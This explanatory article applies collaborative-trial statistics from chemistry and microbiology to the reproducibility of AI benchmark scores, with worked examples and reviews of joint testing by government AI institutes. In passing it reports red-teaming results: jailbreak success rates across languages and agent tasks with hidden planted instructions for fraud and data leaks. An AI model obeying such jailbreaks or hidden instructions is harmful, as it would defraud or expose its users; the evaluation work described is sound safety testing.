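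Laboratories test at random hours because otherwise one in Tokyo and one in London might always test under different loads, and the organiser would mistake the effect of load for a difference between laboratories. Each laboratory repeats the evaluation because, with only one run each, variation between runs would look like disagreement between laboratories. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents and found that a single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the evaluator picked.

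All laboratories also have to use the same questions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems when it tested two of its models, because of infrastructure difficulties. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score would be 70% if the missing problems were excluded and 66.8% if they were counted as failures, so the written method should specify which rule applies.

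The organiser then has to choose between one shared harness and independent ones. With a shared harness, differences between laboratories can come only from accounts, machines, regions, operators and whatever the provider does differently for each customer. This option is closest to ISO 5725's requirement of one method, and it gives the smallest s_L. But a bug in the harness affects every laboratory equally, so the comparison doesn't reveal it.

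If the laboratories write their own harnesses from the same instructions, s_L also includes variation caused by differences in how they read those instructions. A large s_L may then mean that the instructions are poor, which is useful to know before others rely on them.

Some trials have the resources to test both a shared harness and independent ones. Suppose that s_L is 0.8 points with the shared harness and 2.0 points with independent ones. If the two sources of variation are statistically independent, differences between harnesses contribute √(2.0² − 0.8²) = 1.8 points. Better instructions would then reduce s_L far more than matching everyone's accounts and machines.

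### Four laboratories, worked in full

Suppose that four laboratories each make three runs of the same benchmark on the same snapshot.

| Laboratory | Scores (%) | Average | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70, 71, 72 | 71 | 1 |
| B | 73, 74, 75 | 74 | 1 |
| C | 68, 69, 70 | 69 | 1 |
| D | 71, 72, 73 | 72 | 1 |

The calculation follows the basic ISO 5725 model:

1. The average of the four variances is 1, so s_r² = 1 and s_r = 1.0 point.
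2. The overall average is 71.5, and the laboratories' averages differ from it by −0.5, 2.5, −2.5 and 0.5. The squares of these differences add up to 13. Dividing by 3, one less than the number of laboratories, gives a variance of 13/3.
3. Chance variation between runs accounts for part of this. An average of three runs has a variance of s_r²/3, or 1/3, so s_L² = 13/3 − 1/3 = 4 and s_L = 2.0 points.
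4. Adding the two components gives s_R² = 4 + 1 = 5, so s_R = 2.24 points.

The repeatability limit is 2.8 × 1.0 = 2.8 points and the reproducibility limit is 2.8 × 2.24 = 6.3 points.

The data are good evidence that the laboratories differ. If they did not, averages this far apart would occur only about twice in 1,000 such trials. But four laboratories are too few to show how much laboratories in general differ. The next table gives the 95% ranges for the reproducibility limit that larger trials would have given with the same s_r and s_L. The calculation assumes that laboratory effects follow a normal distribution and treats s_r as known.

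| Number of laboratories | Plausible range for the reproducibility limit |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 to 22 points |
| 8 | 4.5 to 12 points |
| 20 | 5.0 to 8.8 points |

With four laboratories, the limit estimated at 6.3 could be anywhere from 4 to 22. Without laboratory B, the estimate would have been 4.8. More runs in each laboratory would hardly reduce this uncertainty, which comes from having only four values of the laboratory effect, B_i. ISO's *Reproducibility of the level of detection (LOD) of binary methods* (2023) stresses the importance of determining the uncertainty of precision estimates. Anyone who publishes an s_R from a small trial should give its range.

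Outlier tests are also nearly useless with four laboratories. An extreme result inflates the standard deviation used to judge it, so no laboratory's average can be more than 1.5 standard deviations from the overall average, and Grubbs' test flags a laboratory only at about 1.49. Removing even one laboratory in four would exceed the limit of two in nine.

*Probability of Identification* (LaBudde and Harnly, 2012) gives similar advice for methods that identify herbal ingredients. With fewer than six laboratories, the conclusions apply only to the laboratories that took part. Eight laboratories give a reasonable estimate, and ten are desirable. The paper suggests enrolling 12 because some will drop out or make mistakes.

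### Pass or fail on a single question

Some evaluations depend on a single yes-or-no question, such as whether a model can complete one dangerous task. Every result is 1 or 0, so two results either match or differ by 1, and a limit of 2.8 s_R means little. Food microbiologists have the same problem when a test reports only whether a bacterium is present. *Analysing collaborative trials for qualitative microbiological methods* (Langton, Chevennement and colleagues, 2002) introduced two measures for it. Accordance is the probability that two results from the same laboratory match, and concordance is the probability that two results from different laboratories match.

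ISO's *Statistical analysis for evaluating the precision of binary measurement methods* (2021) works through a trial in which ten laboratories each tested for *Listeria* five times. Eight detected it every time and two detected it three times out of five. Accordance is the proportion of pairs of results from the same laboratory that match. Five results form ten pairs. In each of the two laboratories with mixed results, three pairs of positives and one pair of negatives match, so accordance there is 0.4. The average over all ten laboratories is (8 × 1 + 2 × 0.4)/10 = 0.88. Concordance, the proportion of matching pairs when the two results come from different laboratories, is 0.85.

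Accordance depends on how often the result is positive, so it is hard to judge alone. If a model completes a task half the time, two attempts match half the time even in a perfect laboratory. Evaluators should therefore compare accordance with concordance. Langton and colleagues use an odds ratio:

odds ratio = accordance × (1 − concordance) / [concordance × (1 − accordance)]

A ratio of 1 means that results from different laboratories match as often as results from the same one. The *Listeria* trial gives 1.3.

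Accordance and concordance can be calculated from the standard deviations used for ordinary scores. If laboratory i gets a positive result with probability p_i, two of its results match with probability p_i² + (1 − p_i)², which equals 1 − 2p_i(1 − p_i). The variance of a single 0-or-1 result is p_i(1 − p_i), so averaging over laboratories gives accordance = 1 − 2s_r². The same reasoning for two different laboratories gives concordance = 1 − 2s_R². In the *Listeria* trial, s_r² is 0.060 and s_R² is 0.076, so accordance is 0.88 and concordance is 0.85.

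A test of whether laboratories differ is better based on the raw counts than on the odds ratio, because the odds-ratio test treats every trial as 100 pairs within laboratories and 100 between them, regardless of its actual size. The two tests can give very different p-values. For the *Listeria* data, the raw counts give p = 0.04 and the odds ratio gives p = 0.34. In another of ISO's examples, with only 15 results, the raw counts give p = 0.14 and the odds ratio gives p = 0.01.

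The grapevine trial shows why one laboratory's consistency can mislead. For one test, Chabirand and colleagues found an accordance of 92.5% but a concordance of only 52.1%. On one sample, each of the five laboratories got the same answer every time it repeated the test, but three got one answer and two got the other. Another test had a slightly lower accordance, 88.5%, but a concordance of 86.4%, so it was much better suited to use in several laboratories. A coding task that needs more memory than some evaluators provide could behave like the first test. Each evaluator would see the task pass every time or fail every time, and would have no reason to suspect the set-up.

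The probability-of-detection model is more direct. It codes results as 1 and 0, applies the usual ISO 5725 calculation, and gives the average detection rate with s_r, s_L and s_R. LaBudde and Harnly adapt it to identification and recommend at least 12 repeats per laboratory, though even that may be too few. In their illustrative data for one mixture, ten laboratories identified the material between 3 and 9 times out of 12. The estimate of s_L was 0.09 (range 0 to 0.28), and the test did not detect a difference between laboratories (p = 0.18). Similarly, 12 attempts each may be too few to show that two evaluators' set-ups differ, even if one reports that a model completes a task 25% of the time and the other reports 75%.

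*A protocol for the validation of qualitative methods of detection (2012)* offers a more useful summary for readers who want to know what other evaluators would find. It estimates the probability of a positive result and the range in which that probability should fall for 95% of laboratories.

### Could evaluation scores have a Horwitz rule?

After many collaborative trials, William Horwitz noticed that the spread between laboratories depended mostly on the concentration of the substance, and surprisingly little on what the substance was or how chemists measured it. The rule is

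relative standard deviation between laboratories (%) = 2 × C^(−0.15)

where C is the concentration as a fraction of the sample's mass. The spread is about 2% for a pure substance, 4% at one part in a hundred and 16% at one part in a million. It doubles each time the concentration falls a hundredfold. Chemists use the rule to judge whether a new method's s_R is unusually large, and an equivalent for benchmarks would be valuable to evaluators who can't organise a trial.

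Part of such a rule already exists for s_r. If chance affects each question independently, s_r can't exceed √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. With 500 questions, this limit is 2.2 percentage points at a score of 50% and 1.0 percentage point at 95%.

No comparable argument applies to s_L, and the evidence so far is discouraging. Extra resources raised scores by 6 points on Terminal-Bench and by 1.5 on SWE-bench, which suggests that the effect depends heavily on the type of task. A rule for s_L would also require hundreds of trials, but nearly all published pairs of model and benchmark have a score from only one party.

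The chemical rule also has a selection effect. Chromatography Online's *Benchmarking analytical methods* notes that methods that are difficult to control never reach a collaborative trial, so the curve describes methods that were already working well. It also reports that repeatability is generally one-half to two-thirds of reproducibility. If benchmarks followed that pattern, an evaluator with an s_r of 1.0 point could expect an s_R of 1.5 to 2.0. The s_R in the four-laboratory example is 2.24, and the two harnesses on SWE-bench Pro, whose scores are 9.5 points apart, imply a standard deviation of 6.7. The chemists' ratio is therefore best treated as an optimistic guess for evaluators who share a written method, and it is unsuitable when their methods differ.

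### When every laboratory calls the same endpoint

Laboratories that call the same endpoint share the provider's servers and therefore their faults, whereas chemistry laboratories have separate instruments whose faults are mostly independent. If a serving fault had lowered every score in the worked example by 3 points, the laboratories would have averaged 68, 71, 66 and 69. The general mean, m, would have fallen by 3 points, but s_r, s_L and s_R would have been unchanged.

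Whether s_R is correct depends on the measurand. It is correct for a claim about the snapshot as served that week, because the fault is then part of the test object. It is too small for a claim about the fixed weights or about results that laboratories obtain in different months.

The organiser can estimate the missing day-to-day variation by repeating part of the trial on other dates. In the earlier example, the between-day variance was 1.71. If that variation affects all laboratories together, two laboratories that test on different days have a standard deviation of √(4 + 1 + 1.71) = 2.6 points each, and the limit rises from 6.3 to 7.3. The organiser can also spread the laboratories over several cloud platforms that sell the same snapshot. At least two laboratories should use each platform, because otherwise nobody can separate the platform's effect from the laboratory's.

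Laboratories that share an endpoint may still test under different conditions. Anthropic has seen, but not formally measured, pass rates fluctuating with the time of day, and suggests that traffic changes the speed of responses. A provider can avoid this by dedicating hardware to its evaluations, which outside evaluators can't easily do. A trial among outside laboratories may therefore overstate the spread that the provider would see in its own tests. It may also miss faults that affect every customer.

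### What a trial costs

The cost depends mainly on whether the benchmark uses agents. Terminal-Bench reports that its leaderboard runs on Terminal-Bench 4.0 used 6.5 billion tokens for Claude Opus 5 and 21.6 billion for Claude Sonnet 5. If a leaderboard run makes five attempts at each task, one attempt at every task with Opus 5 takes about 1.3 billion tokens. The estimates below are for eight laboratories with three runs each. The prices, the staff time (ten days per laboratory at $800 a day) and the length of the short answers are assumptions.

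| | 500 short questions | Agent benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per run | 1 million | 1.3 billion |
| Average price per million tokens | $10 | $1 |
| Model use, 24 runs | $240 | $31,200 |
| Staff | $64,000 | $64,000 |
| Total | About $64,000 | About $95,000 |

The agent benchmark has a lower average price per token because most of its tokens repeat earlier parts of the conversation, which providers usually charge less to process again. The total excludes the cost of the machines that run the containers. Testing five models, to match the five materials in a chemical trial, would raise the cost of model use for the agent benchmark to $156,000.

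Few independent evaluators could pay this cost. Terminal-Bench funds its leaderboard experiments with grants from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, so companies whose models appear on the leaderboard help pay for the experiments. When the questions are short, almost all of the cost is staff, so cutting the number of runs would save almost nothing.

A cheaper design could have three parts:

1. The organiser sends every laboratory the same 200 saved transcripts to grade. These are identical samples in the chemist's sense, since they can't change between laboratories, and the exercise needs no new requests to the model under test.
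2. One laboratory makes the eight runs of the ruggedness test on the full benchmark. For the agent benchmark, this costs about $10,400.
3. Five laboratories each make two runs on a random quarter of the tasks with a shared harness. This costs about $3,250. At three days per laboratory, staff cost another $12,000.

The total cost is about $26,000. Using a quarter of the tasks in the third part doubles s_r from 1.0 to 2.0 points, but the laboratories' averages lose much less precision. An average of two runs has a variance of 2.0²/2 = 2, so if s_L is 2.0, the laboratories' averages have a standard deviation of √(4 + 2) = 2.4 points, compared with 2.1 in the full design. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having five laboratories instead of eight.

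A smaller trial may be enough if the organiser varies the influential factors systematically. Uhlig and Gowik (2018) report that this approach can give reliable results for microbiological tests with as few as five laboratories. For hosted models, an organiser could assign each evaluator a different combination of region, machine type and time of day. However, Uhlig and Gowik's method relies on a known statistical distribution for the number of bacteria in a sample, and evaluators have no such distribution for differences between laboratories.

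Skipping the third part and adding up the effects from the ruggedness test would be even cheaper, but AOAC's *Developing Standards and Validating Performance* (2006) warns that uncertainty estimates built from separate components are normally too low. A single laboratory can vary only the details it thinks of, and unexpected disagreements tend to come from details it missed. Having few laboratories is less of a drawback, though, if only five organisations can run a particular test. For methods that need specialised instruments, Horwitz allows a study to include every laboratory that has one. The study's s_R then describes all the laboratories that currently do the work, and a new one has to show that it can perform as well as they do.

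## What comparisons between evaluators have found

Government AI institutes have run three joint exercises that partly resemble a collaborative trial. Only the first reported the institutes' scores side by side. In that exercise, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, in October and November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published the results that November in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The network later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

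### Three institutes, one model

One benchmark was GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same eight. The US first got 96.4%, the UK 94.8% and Singapore 89.9%, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points.

The institutes then shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how each harness extracted the final answer and to the limit on the model's reasoning length. Singapore's updated score was 96.2%, and the standard deviation fell to 0.9 points. If each score came from one run, these standard deviations directly estimate s_R, and the reproducibility limit fell from 9.5 points to 2.4.

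The two institutes that shared their examples at first had the results that were furthest apart, so agreeing on the prompt was not enough to make results match. Even sharing code does not remove every difference. *The reliability of replications* (2025) describes 85 teams that tried to recompute one published result in social science. Exact matches to the second decimal place were more common among teams with the original code (76.9%) than among teams with only a description (48.1%).

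With only three laboratories, both of the pilot's estimates are very uncertain. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 21 points for the 3.4-point estimate, and from 0.5 to 5.5 for the 0.9-point estimate. The 3.4 is a better guide to how much results differ when evaluators follow a similar plan with separate code, and the 0.9 to how much they differ after evaluators compare notes. The laboratories started debugging because their scores disagreed, so they could have missed a fault that affected all three equally.

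### Why ±0.5 is the wrong yardstick

The US reported a score of 96.4 ± 0.5 and the UK reported 94.8 ± 0.6. These margins are almost certainly question-sampling errors, since the usual formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0.51 and 0.61 for these scores. They allow for the chance that GSM8K contains unusually easy or hard problems. But all three institutes used the same problems, so an easy set would have raised every score and left the gaps between them much the same.

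The US and UK scores differed by 1.6 points. The two stated errors combine to √(0.5² + 0.6²) = 0.8 points, so the gap is about two standard errors and looks borderline. This calculation assumes that the institutes' wrong answers fell on unrelated problems. The US run missed about 48 problems and the UK run about 69, a gap of 21 problems. If those misses were unrelated, the runs would have disagreed on about 112 problems, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of √112, or about 11 problems.

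The same model usually fails on the same hard problems, though. At the other extreme, the UK run would have missed every problem that the US run missed, plus 21 more. The runs would then have disagreed on only 21 problems, all in the same direction, which would almost never happen by chance. The actual number of disagreements is somewhere in between, and anyone with the saved answers could count them. A real difference in set-up seems likely, because the UK presumably used its own worked examples and stayed 1.6 points below the US, while Singapore ended only 0.2 points below.

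The stated errors are therefore probably too wide for comparing institutes on these problems. They are also far too narrow for predicting another institute's result, because they leave out all variation caused by the set-up.

### Different prompts by choice, and dark uncertainty

On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes wrote different prompts to see how much the prompt affected the scores. These are F1 scores, which balance missed answers against wrong ones.

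| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Prescriptive, with extra time spent on tuning | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The standard deviation of the institutes' results is 4.7 points. This is not a reproducibility figure under ISO 5725, because the institutes used three different methods. It still matters to a reader who sees only "82.7 ± 0.3" and would not expect another competent institute to have got 73.3 from the same model.

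The design can't show which part of the US prompt helped, because the reasoning and the instructions changed together. It also can't show how much of the spread in scores came from the prompts and how much from the institutes. If each institute had run all three prompts, the nine scores would have separated the two effects.

Chemists call the spread between laboratories that their stated errors do not explain "dark uncertainty". A simple estimate subtracts the average squared stated error from the variance between laboratories:

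dark uncertainty = √(variance between laboratories − average squared stated error)

Singapore stated no error, so the table uses the average for the other two institutes.

| | Standard deviation between institutes | Dark uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, before debugging | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| GSM8K, after debugging | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Nearly all of the spread on SQuAD 2.0, and on GSM8K before debugging, was dark uncertainty. The 0.7 is probably a little low, because the stated errors are mostly question-sampling error, which cannot cause disagreement between institutes that use the same questions. If the stated errors covered only variation between runs, dark uncertainty would be the same as s_L. The causes of dark uncertainty can be discovered. On GSM8K the institutes found most of the cause by reading transcripts, and on SQuAD 2.0 they had created it themselves.

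These results came from an open-weight model, and even then the International Network of AI Safety Institutes lists model version, numerical precision, hosting and hardware among the choices that can change a score. A closed model would add filters, hidden prompts, account settings and updates that nobody outside the company can see. When Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points, the institutes could attribute the increase to the corrected harness because the weights were public. With a closed model, they would also have had to consider whether the provider had changed something between the two runs.

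### The 2025 exercises on languages and agents

The next two exercises were larger, but they mostly divided the work between institutes instead of having each institute repeat it. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the second took place in February 2025 and the third, on agents, built on it. Singapore's institute published a report on the second exercise, which covered languages, in June 2025, and papers on both exercises followed in 2026.

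| Exercise | Models under test | Who ran the tests | Scores by institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | Two open-weight | Singapore ran all ten languages; Japan reran Japanese and Australia reran Mandarin | Not side by side |
| Agents: fraud and leaks of sensitive information | One closed, one open-weight | Singapore; Korea and France ran variations | Not side by side |
| Agents: cybersecurity | Two open-weight | UK, EU AI Office and Australia | Not side by side |

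*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether the safeguards of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 held up in ten languages. Japan and Australia used the same settings as Singapore but slightly different serving environments, the conditions needed to estimate s_R. However, the published results do not present their scores alongside Singapore's. Singapore also repeated the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, and judged the runs "sufficiently consistent" without giving a figure.

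The closest thing to a comparison is hard to interpret because the two figures may come from different runs, different graders or both. In the joint results, at least one model gave acceptable answers to about 50% of jailbreak prompts in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. In Japan's own section, attacks in Japanese succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time, so the model resisted about 36% of them.

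The markers also differed, because each institute marked the answers in its own languages. A strict Korean marker would therefore affect the scores in the same way as a weak Korean safeguard. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, so differences between markers could account for up to a fifth. In one case, English and French answers about disabling copyright protection had similar content, but only the French marker thought the answer was detailed enough to act on.

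*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the third exercise. In its first part, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with one run per language and model. Agent A was a closed model, and so was one of the two models that graded the results alongside human markers. Both grading models were more lenient than the human markers in most languages but stricter in Mandarin. The difference in Mandarin could be due to the language or to the institute that marked the Mandarin results.

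More than one institute reported on the English results, which allows a rare check on marking. Japan and Australia give percentages for each type of task, which imply the following numbers of passes. Japan warns that the letters it uses for the models may not match those in the main text, but the counts are so close that they probably do.

| English tasks | Number of tasks | Agent A: Japan | Agent A: Australia | Agent B: Japan | Agent B: Australia |
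|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, fraud | 64 | 37 | 36 | 28 | 28 |
| Harmful request, leak | 29 | 9 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Hidden instruction, fraud | 13 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Hidden instruction, leak | 25 | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless request | 25 | 17 | 18 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 156 | 88 | 89 | 41 | 38 |

Overall, the two sets of marks differ by less than 2 percentage points for each agent, which is encouraging. The gap is larger on harmless requests, where agent B's pass rate is 28% in one set and 12% in the other, a difference of four tasks. However, disagreements can cancel out in the overall scores, and Japan's and Australia's judgements were not fully independent because both were checking Singapore's marks.

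Canada's section gives Agent A's overall English pass rate as 57.1%, Korea's as 59.5% and France's as 60%. Seah and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the sections may have used different denominators. For example, 89 passes is 57.1% of 156 tasks but 60.1% of 148, so excluding eight tasks as impossible to judge would be enough to produce the gap between Canada's and France's figures.

Korea also tested the closed agent itself, with five runs at each of 11 temperatures, and found no significant effect of temperature. The grading models scored these runs, so the scores are not directly comparable with the human-marked results.

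The cybersecurity part was closest to a proper trial. To check that their set-ups matched, the three institutes ran baseline tests on two sets of hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each task. Seah and colleagues publish no baseline scores for the separate institutes, so nobody can calculate s_R from the results. They give some standard deviations between attempts, which ranged from about 2 to 5.5 points depending on the benchmark, model and prompt.

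With an s_r of 5 points, averages of ten attempts from two institutes should agree to within 2.8 × 5/√10 = 4.4 points if their set-ups are equivalent. The missing baseline scores could have been checked against this limit. With three averages per model, they would also have given a first, rough estimate of s_L. The later results can't provide this estimate because each institute varied different settings after the baselines.

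### Scoring reproductions in language research

Language technology researchers have more experience measuring disagreement between teams. Belz's *A Metrological Perspective on Reproducibility in NLP* (2022) bases its method directly on the VIM. It treats every score as a measurement of a stated quantity, on a stated object, at a stated time and under listed conditions, such as the code, test set and team.

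Belz recommends working in two phases. A team first repeats the evaluation with all conditions fixed. If the scores vary too much, the team looks for a condition it failed to control, holds it constant and repeats the evaluation. Once the scores are consistent enough, the team deliberately changes conditions and compares the new variation with the baseline. The first phase is seldom possible for published studies, because their original conditions usually can't be recovered.

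The measure of precision is a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, with corrections for small samples:

CV* = (1 + 1/(4n)) × s*/|m|

Here n is the number of scores, m is their mean, and s* is their standard deviation, adjusted upwards because small samples tend to underestimate it. Dividing by the mean removes the units, so readers can compare studies that used different scales.

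Belz applies this to five versions of the essay-grading program described earlier, each with eight scores. CV* was about 4.4% and 4.5% for two versions that used grammatical features, and 16% and 17% for two that used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Belz concludes that the embeddings are particularly hard to reproduce.

The individual scores suggest instead that a single reimplementation caused most of the variation in the version with a CV* of 17%. Seven of that version's eight scores lie between 0.658 and 0.693. The eighth, from a team that rewrote the program, is 0.391. Without it, CV* falls to 2.5%, lower than for the versions with grammatical features. An outlier test of the kind chemists use would have flagged the eighth score.

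A survey that Belz cites found that only 14% of 513 pairs of original and repeated scores were identical. When the scores differed, the repeated score was lower 60% of the time. Belz sees signs that researchers pick their best results to publish. Mistakes in the repeats could also lower the repeated scores, because a missing detail is more likely to break a system than to improve it.

A study's conclusion can hold even when individual scores vary, so Belz's later framework, *QRA++* (2025), also covers rankings and conclusions. *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (2024) applies it, using correlation to compare sets of scores and calculating the proportion of findings that the repeat confirms. Correlation can miss systematic differences, because it is perfect even if one laboratory scores every model exactly 10 points lower than another.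 The three institutes' 2024 pilot tested only one model, so it can't show whether they would have ranked several models in the same order.

Human evaluations have proved much harder to repeat. ReproHum, a project with 20 partner laboratories, planned more than 50 coordinated repeats, according to CiTIUS's *ReproHum*. *Missing information, unresponsive authors, experimental flaws* reports that only 13% of the papers considered had enough obtainable information and few enough obstacles for a repeat to be attempted. All but one of the experiments the team selected turned out to have flaws that made it doubtful whether they were worth repeating.

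The team therefore changed its design to standardise an experiment first and then have it reproduced twice, which is closer to a collaborative trial. This order also seems sensible for AI evaluations, since repeating an evaluation with a broken harness would show only that the harness fails the same way each time.

*Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* estimates that outsiders could repeat about 5% of human evaluations from public information, and about 20% with the authors' help. Where repeats were possible, both the scores and the findings agreed poorly. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) covers the fifth round of the related ReproNLP programme, which added evaluations by language models as a "sanity check" on the human ones.

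### Same data, 3.6% or 54%

The coefficient of variation has a serious weakness for benchmark scores, because it depends on whether results are expressed as accuracies or error rates. The first three GSM8K scores have a mean of 93.7% and a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so the coefficient is 3.6%. As error rates, the same results are 3.6%, 5.2% and 10.1%. The standard deviation is unchanged, but the mean is 6.3%, so the coefficient is 54%. With Belz's corrections for small samples, the two coefficients become 4.4% and 66%.

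Neither version is wrong. Belz advises shifting any scale that does not start at zero, but accuracy and error rate both start at zero. The coefficient on accuracy also falls as models get better, even if laboratories disagree as much as before, because a standard deviation of 2 points is 4% of a score of 50% but only 2.1% of a score of 95%.

This matters because CV* is still in use. *RecourseBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods that advise people how to get an automated decision reversed, adopted it to assess its own reproductions. For percentage scores, a standard deviation in points is safer because it is the same for accuracy and error rate. Evaluators comparing very different score levels can use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of correct to wrong answers. On that scale, the pilot's first three scores have a standard deviation of 0.56, whether the evaluator counts correct answers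 or errors.

### Developers' scores and independent scores

The disagreement readers see most often is between a developer's score and an independent one. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which developed the benchmark, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%.

Epoch AI suggested OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computing power, and noted that the question sets differed, with 180 problems in one and 290 in the other. The released model was also not the one OpenAI had previewed. Because the model and so many other conditions changed at once, the gap provides almost no information about measurement precision. It does show that a buyer could not assume the announced score applied to the released product.

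Two gaps described earlier are easier to explain. Computing resources probably contributed to the gap between Anthropic's Terminal-Bench scores and those on the official leaderboard. The treatment of blocked questions accounts for most of the gap between Anthropic's and Vals AI's scores on GPQA Diamond.

Developers may get higher scores than independent evaluators because they know which prompts and settings suit their models or, less defensibly, because they choose which results to publish. An independent evaluator can separate some of these effects by testing the released snapshot twice, once with the developer's harness and once with its own. Suppose the developer reports 80%, and the evaluator gets 78% with the developer's harness and 72% with its own. Apart from chance variation between runs, the harness accounts for 6 points of the 8-point gap. The other 2 could come from chance, the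 serving stack or the developer's choice of which run to report. Repeat runs would show whether chance alone could explain them.

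## Reporting the result and comparing it with a limit

When a developer reports 80% and an independent evaluator gets 72%, readers can judge the gap only if each score comes with an uncertainty statement. To write one, the evaluator lists everything that could have changed the score and marks each effect as measured, estimated or left out. The evaluator then combines the effects that matter for the claim.

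### Building an uncertainty statement

On the hypothetical 500-question benchmark from earlier, a model averages 70% over 24 runs, four on each of six days. Four laboratories have also compared their results on the same snapshot in the same period.

| Source of variation | Status | Standard deviation of the reported average |
|---|---|---|
| Chance between runs, including inconsistent grading | Measured over 24 runs | 1.0/√24 = 0.20 points |
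| Differences between days | Measured over six days | 1.3/√6 = 0.53 points |
| Differences between evaluators | Estimated from four laboratories | 2.0 points |
| Choice of questions | Estimated from how much difficulty varies | 1.79 points |
| Changes to the model after the last test | Left out | Unknown |
| A fault that every evaluator's harness shares | Left out | Unknown |

The last two rows belong in the statement even without numbers, because readers may otherwise assume that the total covers them.

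Variances from independent sources of error add, so the evaluator squares the standard deviations that apply to the claim, adds the squares and takes the square root. The reported score plus or minus twice that figure gives a range with roughly 95% coverage.

| Claim | Combined standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| This evaluator's average, on these questions in this period | √(0.20² + 0.53²) = 0.57 | ±1.1 points |
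| What evaluators in general would find on these questions | √(0.57² + 2.0²) = 2.08 | ±4.2 points |
| What they would find on similar questions | √(2.08² + 1.79²) = 2.74 | ±5.5 points |

The second and third ranges are too narrow if the 2.0 comes from only four laboratories. The multiplier for the second should then be about 3 instead of 2, which widens that range to more than ±6 points.

Some of these figures contain others, so an evaluator can easily count the same variation twice. If the harness graded every run afresh, s_r already includes the grader's inconsistency. The usual standard error of 2.05 points includes both the choice of questions and chance variation between attempts, so the table uses 1.79 instead. Differences between days need the most care. s_L already contains them if the laboratories tested in different weeks, but if they all tested in the same few days, s_L leaves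 them out and the evaluator should add them.

An evaluator who finds a known error should correct the score instead of widening the range. Suppose experts read 200 correct answers and find that the harness marked six of them wrong. If the harness never marks a wrong answer correct, a score of 70% becomes 70/0.97, or 72.2%. The correction has its own standard deviation of about 0.9 points because it is estimated from 200 answers, and the evaluator adds this to the table as another row.

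The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also separates claims about a fixed set of questions from broader ones. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) introduces NIST's report AI 800-3, which uses "benchmark accuracy" for the fixed set and "generalized accuracy" for the broader claims. NIST compared methods on results from 22 models. On GPQA Diamond, the usual formula gave ranges that were much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

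For generalized accuracy, NIST also tried a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, for one AI model, this is

ln(p_i/(1 − p_i)) = a + d_i

where p_i is the chance of a correct answer to question i, a is the AI model's overall level, and d_i is how much easier or harder the question is than average. The method assumes that the d_i follow a normal distribution. When its assumptions suit the data, it gives narrower ranges from the same answers. It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, the models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, but their answers to individual questions were more consistent on one set than on the other. All of this uses one evaluator's data, so s_L still has to come from elsewhere.

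### A model statement

For the example above, the published statement could read:

> Snapshot M scored 70.0% on the 500 questions of benchmark B, version 1.0. We requested it by its dated name through the developer's own API, with the default filters on. The score is the average of 24 runs on six days between 2 and 20 November 2026, with harness H, version 2.3. Runs on the same day had a standard deviation (s_r) of 1.0 point, and the standard deviation between days was 1.3 points. Results from four laboratories that used the same written method in the same period had a reproducibility standard deviation (s_R) of 2.2 points. Single runs from two laboratories using this method should differ by no more than 6.3 points in 95% of cases, but because this estimate is based on only four laboratories, the true limit could be anywhere from 4 to 22 points. These figures do not cover later dates, other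 platforms, other harnesses or other questions.

An evaluator without interlaboratory data should write "s_R not measured" and leave out the sentence about agreement. The run logs described earlier contain the remaining details.

System cards often give only a model name, a benchmark and a percentage in their summary tables. One such score is "Claude Fable 5, Terminal-Bench 2.1: 84.3%". Using details that Anthropic gives elsewhere in the card, a fuller version would be:

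Claude Fable 5 completed 84.3% of 445 trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with its filters on and Opus 4.8 taking over after refusals. Opus 4.8 took over in 20.9% of trials. If the same tasks were run again in the same way, chance would give the average score a standard deviation of at most 1.7 points. As an estimate of performance on similar new tasks, the score has a standard error between 1.7 and 3.9 points. These trials do not measure differences between evaluators. The score does not apply to developers who have not turned on the fallback.

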